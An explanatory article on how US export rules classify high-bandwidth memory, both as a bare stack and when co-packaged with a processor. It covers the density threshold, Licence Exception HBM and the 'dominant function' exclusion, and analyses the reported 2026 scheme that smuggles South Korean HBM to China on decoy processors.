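# How US export rules treat high-bandwidth memory packaged with a processor, and the smuggling from South Korea to China reported in November 2026

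## High-bandwidth memory and the US system of export controls

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked chips and supplies data to a processor much faster than ordinary memory. Nearly all advanced AI chips contain it. Since December 2024 the United States has required a licence to send HBM to China as a separate product, and its stated policy is to presume refusal when the buyer is a Chinese company. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described how smugglers get around this rule. As Stan (2026) summarises it in *HBM smuggling*, a chip design firm makes processors too weak for data centres, packaging firms attach South Korean HBM to them, and the packages travel to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Workshops in mainland China then remove the memory and discard the rest. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade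 control loophole to bring banned HBM* described the packages as legal exports, although HBM sent to China separately requires a licence.

### What HBM is

The working memory of an ordinary computer is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). It usually sits on a separate module some centimetres from the processor, and a standard desktop module exchanges data with the processor over 64 lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same basic kind of memory chip, but the manufacturer grinds the chips thin, piles eight, twelve or more of them on top of one another, and runs thousands of vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, through them. The bottom chip is usually a logic chip, called the base die, which passes signals between the memory and the outside. The finished unit is called a stack and measures roughly a centimetre on each side.

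HBM gets its speed mainly from the width of its connection to the processor. A stack of HBM3E, the generation named in the November 2026 report, has 1,024 data lines, and the newer HBM4 doubles that number, according to NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit that many lines in so small a space, so chipmakers set the processor and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base with much finer wiring. They mount the interposer on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. The result is a co-packaged chip, a single package that holds a processor and one or more HBM stacks. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version of this method Chip on Wafer on Substrate, or CoWoS. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank,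 describes this combination of HBM and a processor as the basic blueprint of every advanced AI chip. It also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM accounts for about half the cost of making an NVIDIA AI chip.

The memory company sells the stack as a finished part, and another company usually packages it with a processor, using very small solder joints. Enough heat can detach the stack so that it can be sold separately again, though this risks damaging it.

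### Why a processor needs the bandwidth

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, from memory again. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on speeding up this process, puts the weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 at 670 gigabytes. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, producing a token takes only one or two arithmetic operations for every byte fetched.

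NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra shows how lopsided this is. NVIDIA lists eight stacks of HBM3E on each chip, with twelve memory chips in each stack. Together they hold 288 gigabytes and deliver 8 terabytes per second over 8,192 lines. The processor can perform 15 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers. Dividing the second speed by the first gives

15,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second = 1,875 operations per byte.

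The chip would have to perform about 1,875 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied. At two operations per byte, it uses roughly a tenth of one per cent of its capacity. Four-bit weights, which fit two to a byte, only double that share. The chip needs 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so a model that filled the memory and used every weight for every token could generate at most about 28 tokens per second for one user. A faster processor would not raise that limit. Reading the same amount of data over the link to the host computer's ordinary memory, which NVIDIA rates at 256 gigabytes per second, would take more than a second.

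Operators recover much of the lost capacity by serving many users at once, which lets the processor apply each fetched weight to many requests. Reading a long prompt is also far heavier on arithmetic than writing the reply, and can bring the chip close to its peak arithmetic rate. *LIMINAL* (2025) modelled a range of possible chip designs and found that they used 1 per cent or less of their main arithmetic capacity when few requests shared the chip. In a few cases with many short requests, the processor was the limit rather than the memory.

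Memory bandwidth still limits text generation on newer hardware. NVIDIA's Rubin chip is now in full production. Its HBM4 delivers 19.2 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA rates the processor at 35 quadrillion four-bit operations per second. The processor can therefore perform about 1,820 operations for each byte the memory delivers, almost the same ratio as before. NVIDIA's technical description of Rubin calls text generation "fundamentally memory subsystem bound".

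Given these ratios, a chip with a tenth of Blackwell Ultra's arithmetic throughput and the same eight memory stacks would generate text for a single user at nearly the same speed. For a country that cannot buy the best processors, good memory can therefore make up for a mediocre processor in this kind of work, but not the reverse.

### Who makes it

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50, 33 and 18 per cent respectively, with most of that revenue still coming from HBM3E. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based the estimate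 on South Korean export statistics, before either company had published its results.

The Chinese memory maker CXMT held 10 per cent of the general DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 per cent a year earlier, but Counterpoint Research does not list it among the sellers of HBM. Stacking memory chips is a separate skill from making them, and it needs special equipment to connect the chips vertically. The United States restricted exports of the more advanced versions of that equipment to China in the same month as it restricted HBM.

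Chinese designers of AI chips have therefore bought their memory abroad. According to CSIS, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, was getting its HBM from the three foreign makers at the end of 2024, mainly from Samsung. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* says that people who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C found memory from both Samsung and SK hynix. This dependence seems to have continued after the ban. The Information reported, according to Stan, that Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from the same two companies, and that Chinese makers cannot produce enough. SK hynix says that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies say that they comply with export rules.

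### How the United States controls exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. Most of these rules depend on what the item is and where it is going.

Each type of item on the agency's control list has a control number, formally an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and exporters normally work out for themselves which number fits their product. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods such as equipment and components. A B in place of the A would mean production equipment, a D software, and an E technology, meaning technical know-how. The letters after the decimal point mark subdivisions. Powerful processors fall under 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and HBM falls under 3A090.c.

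The exporter then checks the control number against the destination, because BIS sorts countries into groups and the same number may require a licence for one group but not another. For HBM, the relevant group is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. CSIS counts 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. These rules count Hong Kong as part of China, and they list Macau separately but treat it the same way. Exporters may apply for a licence, but BIS's published policy for HBM sold to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country is a "presumption of denial", which comes close to a ban.

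Other rules depend on who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The Entity List names organisations, including Huawei, to which exports need a special licence. This requirement can apply even to goods that could otherwise be exported freely. End-use rules similarly restrict exports for certain activities, such as building supercomputers or making advanced chips in China. For example, Taiwan is not in group D:5, so shipping HBM there from South Korea does not in itself require a licence. But the shipment does need one if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the stacks are for a company headquartered in China.

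US controls on HBM reach Samsung and SK hynix through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The first Trump administration used this approach in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC's factories relied on American machines. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK hynix also rely on American machines for all their chips. Their HBM can therefore fall under US rules even if it never enters the United States.

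In practice, the control number matters more than the rules about users and uses, because anyone can check it against the product's specifications. It is much harder to establish who the real customer is and what that customer intends. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends heavily on exporters to ask the right questions. People in the industry told CSIS that Huawei and other Chinese firms had kept buying restricted equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the sellers. A technique that changes an item's control number is attractive because it removes the requirement that is hardest to evade by lying about the customer.

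### From processors to memory, 2022 to 2024

The controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022. BIS created control numbers 3A090 for high-performance processors and 4A090 for computers containing them, and restricted some of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also added two foreign direct product rules to cover chips made outside the United States. BIS said it was concerned that China could use such processors, including for AI, to modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations behind weapons design and run mass surveillance.

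NVIDIA responded with processors for the Chinese market that fell just below the 2022 limits. In October 2023 BIS changed the way it measured processors and added provisions against circumvention. The 2022 licence requirement for processors had been aimed at China. BIS also extended it to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, partly because chips could reach China through third countries.

Both rounds of controls left memory largely unrestricted. Some rules on particular users and uses applied to it, but CSIS judges that they made no strategic difference, and Chinese firms kept buying HBM in very large quantities. The omission was understandable in 2022, because anyone who bought a finished AI chip also got its HBM, so limits on powerful processors also kept out the memory packaged with them. This left a gap once Chinese companies began designing their own processors, because they could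 then import only the HBM, which they could not make.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list as 3A090.c, through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS gave two connected reasons. First, as processors get faster, memory has to grow in capacity and bandwidth with them, or else "the full capabilities of the processor cannot be realized". Second, "indigenous PRC advanced computing ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] rely upon imported HBM", so restricting the memory would slow Chinese attempts to produce advanced AI chips at home. BIS was therefore concerned about HBM because a Chinese manufacturer could combine it with a Chinese processor.

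The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025, according to TechRadar, that China had accumulated about 13 million HBM stacks, including about 7 million acquired between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, as in Blackwell Ultra, 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million processors. If the estimate is roughly right, the stockpile would have considerably delayed the shortage that BIS wanted to create.

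## What the ban on separately sold HBM covers

Control number 3A090.c covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density "greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter", according to *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS named no manufacturers, products or generations in the entry. An exporter can determine whether a stack is covered from its bandwidth and area.

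### The density test

Memory bandwidth density is the amount of data a stack can deliver each second, in gigabytes, divided by the area it takes up, in square millimetres. HBM2, a generation that went into production in 2016, has 1,024 data lines that each carry 2 gigabits per second. A byte has eight bits, so one stack delivers

1,024 × 2 ÷ 8 = 256 gigabytes per second.

The stack measures 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or about 92 square millimetres, so its density is 256 ÷ 92, or about 2.8. Memory that was already eight years old when BIS wrote the rule therefore exceeds the limit.

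HBM3E is far over it. Micron rates its twelve-chip version at more than 1.2 terabytes per second. At 9.6 gigabits per second on each line, the figure is 1,229 gigabytes per second, and a stack about 11 millimetres on each side has an area of 121 square millimetres:

1,229 ÷ 121 ≈ 10.2.

Slower versions have only slightly lower densities. AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* reports that SK hynix was aiming for 8 gigabits per second on each line of its own HBM3E. That works out at 1,024 gigabytes per second and a density of 8.5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. GDDR6, the memory on many gaming graphics cards, delivers about 64 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimetre package, a density of 0.4.

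The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold of 2. The threshold therefore separates HBM from other kinds of memory, but not the best HBM from the rest.

BIS had first limited processing speed alone in its processor rules, but it limited HBM by density because a limit on bandwidth alone is easy to design around. If the limit had been 1,000 gigabytes per second per stack, a manufacturer could have made a stack with half the area and half the data lines of HBM3E, which would deliver about 614 gigabytes per second and need no licence. A chip designer could then fit two of these in the space of one ordinary stack and get the full 1,229. Halving a stack halves both its bandwidth and its area, so its density stays at 10.2. BIS said it used density so that the controls would still apply if a chip uses more and smaller HBM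 units "at little additional cost".

Increasing the area lowers the density, but this is unattractive for a bare stack. An HBM3E stack would have to cover more than 614 square millimetres, five times its present size, to bring its density down to 2. For a stack inside a package, however, BIS told exporters to calculate the density from the bandwidth and area of the whole package.

BIS clarified that 3A090.c covers stacks that do not follow the standards of JEDEC, the industry body that defines each generation of memory, as long as their density is above 2. A Chinese customer therefore could not avoid the ban by ordering a stack with an unusual number of data lines. BIS also clarified that the entry covers HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface. The entry excludes chips that combine HBM and logic and mainly do processing. Because a stack's base die is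 usually a logic chip, a seller might have argued without the second clarification that any stack was a combined chip.

Designs and software for HBM come under separate control numbers, 3E001 and 3D001, which apply to the same destinations. A memory company also needs a licence to send a Chinese partner the technical know-how to make such stacks.

### How US law reaches memory made in South Korea

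A control number has legal effect only on items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Goods in the United States and American-made goods abroad are subject to the EAR. A stack that a Korean company makes in South Korea is subject to them through the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h). BIS originally wrote this rule for processors and extended it to 3A090.c in December 2024.

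The first part of such a rule concerns how the item was made. A chip can qualify if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It can also qualify if the factory it came out of, or a "major component" of that factory, is itself a product of US technology or software. A single machine can count as a major component. This second route is very wide. When BIS explained a related rule on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it said US tools were so common in chip factories that one could presume any integrated circuit had been made with at least one. It also counted assembly, testing and packaging, along with work on the silicon wafer, as part of producing a chip, and said this was its usual approach to integrated circuits.

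The second part is about where the item is going and who will receive it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its foreign direct product rules cover "specific combinations of items, destinations, end users, or end uses". So the use of American machines in a Korean factory does not by itself mean that everything the factory sells needs a licence.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also gave the agency the power to tell a company directly that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and which licence requirements apply to them. If the agency gives this notice orally, it must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that has received no such notice still has to follow the general rules.

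South Korea's position as an ally does not exempt its HBM. BIS waives the licence requirement for certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment if the exporter has no Chinese parent and is in a listed partner country or a country with equivalent controls. The HBM requirement, which comes next in the regulations, has no such waiver. Its only exemption is for deemed exports, which are releases of technology or software to a foreign national, such as an engineer at the company, and do not involve a shipment.

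### Which journeys need a licence

HBM has two licence requirements, the first of which depends on the destination. *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations, requires a licence to send 3A090.c items to Macau or any country in group D:5, or to transfer them within those places. The requirement also covers Hong Kong.

The second requirement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's end-use rules (*§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*), depends on the buyer. It applies to HBM going anywhere else for a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. This stops a Chinese chip designer from simply having its memory delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. However, it binds the exporter only if the exporter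 knows, or has reason to know, these facts at the time of shipment.

For a bare HBM stack leaving South Korea, and leaving aside the special rules for companies on the Entity List, the two requirements work out as follows:

| Destination | Headquarters of the buyer or its parent | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Macau or another D:5 destination | Macau or a D:5 country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
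| China, Hong Kong, Macau or another D:5 destination | Anywhere else | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Anywhere else | Macau or a D:5 country, and the seller knows it | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere else | No | None |

The rule in the second row protects foreign companies with operations in China. A Korean or American company must apply for a licence to send HBM to its own plant there, but it can expect to get one.

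There is some doubt about the third row. In December 2024 BIS wrote that it would treat these applications in line with its presumption of denial for other 3A090 items. But section 744.23 also provides for case-by-case review of 3A090 items, excluding only data-centre products that meet the limits for powerful processors in 3A090.a. Read literally, this could allow the milder review for HBM, which is a 3A090 item. A Chinese buyer would be unwise to count on that reading, because it conflicts with BIS's explanation.

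Fewer destinations are restricted for HBM than for processors. Exporters need a licence to send processors under 3A090.b, the less powerful of the two restricted classes, to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. According to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, HBM may go to a country in D:1 or D:4 without a licence if the country is not also in D:5 and no rule on end users, end uses or sanctions applies.

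Later rule changes have left all this in place. The January 2025 rule amended the entry for powerful processors and adjusted the equipment requirement in section 742.6, but not the HBM requirement beside it. The online text for 8 June 2026 has the same HBM licence requirement and review policy as in December 2024. By June 2026 BIS was willing to consider exports of some processors to China case by case, but it had made no similar concession for separately sold HBM.

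### The trip to the packaging firm

As the last row of the table shows, neither license requirement covers the shipment on which the reported scheme depends. For example, a Korean manufacturer might sell 10,000 stacks of HBM3E to a chip designer in Taiwan and deliver them to a packaging firm there. The stacks are well above the density threshold, but if neither the designer nor the packaging firm has a Chinese parent, neither requirement applies and BIS has no application to examine. The result is the same if the packaging firm is in South Korea, because the destination requirement covers transfers within a country only if they take place in Macau or a D:5 country.

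BIS had good reason not to restrict such shipments, because the industry routinely sends HBM to packaging firms. Micron requires buyers of its HBM2E to arrange the packaging themselves, and NVIDIA's chips depend on HBM stacks from Korea reaching TSMC in Taiwan. Requiring a licence for every shipment to a packaging firm would have made American companies' own production depend on BIS's approval, and BIS says it designs its chip controls to avoid significant disruption to global supply chains.

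This leaves the rule on Chinese buyers as the main restriction at this stage. It works well against a subsidiary that openly belongs to a Chinese group, and reasonably well against a front company if the seller asks questions. It is much less clear how the rule applies to a designer that really is headquartered in Taiwan but sells its chips only in China, because the memory could be considered to be for either the designer or its Chinese customers. When explaining its licence exception for HBM, BIS described the packaging site as the end user, which gives some support to the view that the site is the memory's final destination.

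BIS extended a temporary general licence to HBM until 31 December 2026 to give companies time to adjust. The licence, which authorises a class of shipments without individual applications, rests on a similar assumption. It allows HBM to end up in any country once it is part of another product, unless that product is one of the advanced computing items the licence lists. BIS explained that some HBM goes into consumer electronics that are of no concern for advanced AI. It added that anyone who later ships the product must still check which rules apply to the product, its use and the parties involved.

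### Licence Exception HBM

A licence exception lets exporters ship a controlled item without applying for a licence if they meet set conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one for HBM in the same December 2024 rule to let US and allied companies keep using packaging sites in countries such as China when they could account for the memory they sent. *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out the conditions, which are the most detailed checks on HBM that BIS has written.

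The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a country in group A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies, and must not have a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. South Korea is in A:5, so Samsung and SK hynix qualify, as does Micron. Most of their current products are ineligible, because the exception covers only HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS considered anything faster too sensitive. Ordinary HBM2, at 2.8, is eligible, but the fastest HBM2 delivers 307 gigabytes per second from the same area, or about 3.34, which is slightly above the limit. HBM2E, the next generation, reaches about 460 gigabytes per second, so a stack would need an area of about 140 square millimetres to qualify. HBM3E, at around 10, is far above the limit.

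*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a notice for US exporters, describes the exception as covering "certain less advanced HBM units" and introduces a code for it. Exporters enter such codes in their electronic filings for goods leaving the United States. A shipment from South Korea does not go through that system, so BIS gets no equivalent record.

For shipments to China and the other D:5 destinations, the company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly. BIS wanted the memory seller to know who that company was, and it considered distributors a particular diversion risk. The exporter must ship the stacks directly to the packaging site. Distributors may not receive them, and other intermediaries may receive them only if the packaging site has hired them for freight or customs work. A packaging site in Macau or a D:5 country may not also produce advanced chips.

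After packaging, the site may itself send the finished chips to the designer if it is headquartered in the United States or a country in groups A:5 or A:6 (two groups of allies and partners) and has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must confirm in writing to the chips' producer that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. The parties must keep this confirmation as an export record, and BIS can ask for a copy.

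BIS trusts other packaging sites less, so they must return all the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter counts the HBM stacks inside the chips and compares the total with the number it sent out. The chips may go on to the designer only after this check, and the count becomes an export record.

A difference of more than 1 per cent is a "red flag", BIS's term for a sign that an export may be going to a prohibited destination, user or use. For example, if an exporter sends out 10,000 stacks and finds 9,850 in the returned chips, 1.5 per cent are missing. The exporter must then hold back the finished chips, and may not send more HBM to the designer or the packaging site until it can explain the difference. If it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days of discovering the difference. The report must give the date of shipment, the quantities sent and returned, the designer, the packaging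 site's name and address, the end use, and what the exporter has done about the problem. BIS expected to receive about ten reports a year.

These checks would make it hard for a packaging firm to sell a large number of stacks on the side. They would do little to stop someone from removing the memory later, because the exporter counts the stacks before the finished chips go to the designer, and nobody has to count them afterwards. The exception also generally requires the finished chip to stay below the performance limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so that the memory does not end up in a powerful AI chip, but a processor made only to carry memory across a border would easily meet that requirement. The density ceiling, however, keeps modern HBM out of this channel.

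BIS clearly recognised that memory could go missing at the packaging stage. But the buyer conditions, written confirmations and stack counts apply only to companies that use the exception, and a company that does not need a licence does not need the exception. An exporter that uses the exception to send HBM2 to an independent packaging firm in China has to count every stack that comes back, while the Korean manufacturer in the earlier example can send 10,000 stacks of HBM3E, each with nearly five times the bandwidth, to a packaging firm in Taiwan without having to count them.

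## How the rules judge HBM packaged with a processor

Suppose the packaging firm in Taiwan has attached its 10,000 stacks of HBM3E to processors, and the chip designer wants to send the co-packaged chips to Hong Kong. The designer must work out a new control number because the memory is no longer separate. Whether the chips count as memory or as processors depends on the five-sentence technical note to 3A090.c, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with the entry in December 2024.

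### The wording of the exclusion

Under the note, 3A090.c does not cover a package that holds both HBM and a logic chip (a chip that calculates or controls rather than stores) "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". This excludes ordinary AI chips from the entry. An X-ray would show whether a package holds both kinds of chip, but deciding whether its main function is processing takes judgement, and BIS gave exporters little guidance.

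The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems never to have defined "dominant function". Its regulations put double quotation marks around terms defined in section 772.1, the general list of definitions. The note puts single quotation marks around 'memory bandwidth density', which it defines on the spot, but puts no quotation marks around "dominant function". In January 2025 BIS added five definitions to section 772.1, including one for packaging firms, but none for this phrase. Its list of changes to the December 2024 rule does not include the note, and TechRadar was still quoting the same wording in November 2026.

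Cost is unlikely to be the test. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half the cost of an NVIDIA AI chip, so a cost test would make the industry's standard product a borderline case. BIS plainly did not intend that, since it wrote in the same rule that advanced AI chips with HBM fall outside 3A090.c. It is more natural to read the test as being about what the package does when it runs. In an AI chip, the processor fetches numbers from the memory, calculates with them and sends out results, and the memory is there to supply the processor. But a very slow processor does the same, and BIS set no minimum speed. It is also unclear whether a package's "function" includes the reason somebody buys it. That matters for a decoy processor, which a designer makes only to get the attached memory exported. TechRadar doubts that a package with such a processor meets the condition.

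The note's last sentence limits the exclusion by keeping HBM under 3A090.c if it is "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" with a physical layer, or PHY. A control interface passes commands and data between the memory and another device, and the physical layer is the circuitry that sends and receives the electrical signals. Neither does any calculating for the user. A stack of HBM3E packaged with a cheap controller therefore needs a licence for China, just as the bare stack does. Without the note's last sentence, a seller could have tried to sell that package as a processor because it contained a logic chip.

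Memory packaged with only a controller therefore remains subject to the HBM control, while memory packaged with a processor, as in NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, is not. Many designs fall between these two, and the note gives no numerical threshold for classifying them. A controller with a few small arithmetic units added can calculate, but an exporter cannot tell from the note how many units would make processing its dominant function.

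The word "permanently" appears only in the sentence about controllers. The exclusion requires only that the memory and the processor share a package, whether the memory stack comes off with moderate heat or can't be removed intact.

Short descriptions of the rule tend to omit the condition about dominant function. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that the ban "is specifically for raw HBM packages" and that chips containing HBM could still go to China if they stayed under the limits on processing speed (quoted in the forum thread *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*). The Information likewise described the rules as banning shipments of HBM chips "on their own". Both summaries are fair for a genuine processor, but they leave out the condition that an exporter of a decoy would find hardest to meet.

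### Why BIS left packaged memory out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM to keep it out of AI chips made in China. In December 2024 it wrote that it was concerned with HBM "exported as a stand-alone commodity". BIS wrote that once the memory is part of another product, the controls on that product are "sufficient to address the export control concerns".

The argument works well for the cases BIS seems to have had in mind. A Blackwell Ultra sent to Shanghai already needs a licence because of its processor, so a second requirement for the memory would add paperwork without protecting anything. If the memory is in consumer electronics that are no use for advanced AI, BIS has little reason to require a licence for the product. Controlling every product that contains HBM would have made BIS responsible for many harmless shipments. The agency also pointed exporters classifying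 such products to section 770.2(b), its standing interpretation on how to classify the parts of machinery and equipment.

But the argument depends on an assumption BIS did not state, that nobody will take the memory out again. Say the designer puts two stacks in each package and sends 5,000 packages to Hong Kong. If the packages stay whole, the buyers have 5,000 weak processors, which the controls on processors are meant to allow. If a workshop in Shenzhen removes the stacks, the buyers have 10,000 stacks of HBM3E, enough for 1,250 AI chips with eight stacks each. BIS wrote 3A090.c to prevent that, but the controls on the finished product cannot, because they measure the processor, which the workshop throws away.

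BIS excluded separate HBM from two licence exceptions for AI chips, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, because someone might divert the memory "for incorporation into other items" useful for training advanced AI. It said the controls on the larger product address this concern once the memory is inside. Exporters may therefore use those exceptions for a chip that contains HBM if the chip itself qualifies. In its explanation of the HBM entry, BIS did not consider what happens if someone diverts the larger product to remove the memory.

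The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was more careful with processors. Data-centre operators buy whole servers, so sellers could easily avoid a rule that covered only loose chips by installing them in a machine first. In October 2023, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added paragraphs ending in .z to nine other control numbers, to cover products that meet or exceed the limits for powerful processors. A computer containing such a chip is still controlled even though its main entry on the list concerns something else.

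In December 2024 BIS decided against doing the same for memory. Under a note to 3A090, the limit in 3A090.c is now ignored when deciding whether a product belongs in a .z paragraph. If the designer in Taiwan mounts its weak chips on circuit boards and the boards in servers, the HBM inside does not bring the servers under control. Controlled memory, unlike a controlled processor, is usually freed from the licence requirement when it is put into a larger product.

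There was a practical case for treating the two differently. A working AI chip is just as useful after someone removes it from a server, and servers are built so technicians can replace parts. HBM packaged with a processor is much harder to recover intact, so in 2024 BIS could reasonably have thought that recovering it in bulk would be unprofitable. The exclusion's weakness is that it applies no matter how easily the memory can be removed or how much it is worth afterwards.

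### How the rules measure a processor

Once the exclusion applies, only the processor's performance determines whether the package falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. BIS measures that performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is the computing power of the whole chip, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon.

TPP starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Running a language model consists mostly of this operation. The formula is

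TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 4,800 either way.

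Several instructions stop designers from choosing a favourably low figure. The exporter must use the theoretical peak, which is assumed to be the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If the chip reaches different values at different bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. If the package contains several processing units, the exporter must add their TPPs together. One instruction favours the manufacturer: BIS uses the speed for dense calculations, which is lower than the speed data sheets often quote for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

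Performance density is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area,

where the area is in square millimetres and a die is a single piece of silicon. BIS counts only logic dies whose manufacturing process uses non-planar transistors, the upright kind found in modern processors. Two chips with the same TPP can thus have very different densities, and the smaller one has the higher figure.

The limits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security republished unchanged in February 2025, combine the two measures:

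| Control number | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more, but less than 4,800 | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A chip in any of these rows needs a licence for China. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of modern logic has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. At the same TPP but with 500 square millimetres of logic, the density is 4 and the chip falls under 3A090.b. At 700 square millimetres, the density is 2.9 and the chip falls under neither.

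A separate note relaxes the limits for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards. These chips come under 3A090.a or 3A090.b only if their TPP is at least 4,800. The note makes no difference to chips with a TPP below 1,600, because every row of the table requires at least that much.

Adding HBM can never push a chip over these limits, because neither formula includes memory. TPP depends on arithmetic speed and the bit length of the numbers. Performance density divides TPP by the area of the logic dies, which do not include memory chips. The only part of an HBM stack that might count is its base die, if the manufacturer made it with non-planar transistors. Counting it would lower the density and make the package less likely to need a licence.

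The processor formulas do not count memory bandwidth, which is odd because BIS justified the rule by pointing out that a fast processor cannot reach its full speed without fast memory. TPP measures a speed that the chip reaches only when data arrive in time. In 2024 BIS responded by restricting the memory separately and left the processor formulas unchanged. Later proposals would count memory bandwidth as well.

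### A weak processor with fast memory

Take a processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and no faster at any other length. On the data-sheet convention that is 50 trillion multiply-accumulate operations, so

TPP = 2 × 50 × 8 = 800.

This TPP is half of 1,600, the lowest figure in the table. Suppose the processor is also small and modern, with 100 square millimetres of applicable die area. Its performance density is 800 ÷ 100 = 8, well above 5.92, but the density has no effect because the TPP is too low.

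The designer can attach one stack of HBM3E or eight to this processor without changing its TPP or performance density. But putting two of the processors in one package would bring the total TPP to 1,600 while the density stayed at 8, so the package would fall under 3A090.a.

Blackwell Ultra performs 15,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. With eight stacks on each, the two packages compare as follows:

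| | Weak processor | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 800 | 60,000 |
| Stacks of HBM3E | 8 | 8 |
| Likely control number | 3A991.p, if the exclusion applies | 3A090.a |
| Licence for China | Not on the basis of the control number | Required |

The amount of memory in a package doesn't affect its TPP. Blackwell Ultra's TPP would still be 60,000 if NVIDIA sold it without memory, and the weak package's would still be 800 with twice as many HBM stacks.

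ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes 3A991.p as an entry for integrated circuits not elsewhere specified ("n.e.s.") that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. The weak processor, at 100 trillion, is well over that threshold. BIS made a matching change to 3A991.p in October 2023, when it introduced the present versions of 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Because 3A991.p covers only chips that no other entry specifies, the weak package belongs there only if the exclusion removes it from 3A090.c. If processing is not the package's dominant function, it may still be controlled memory.

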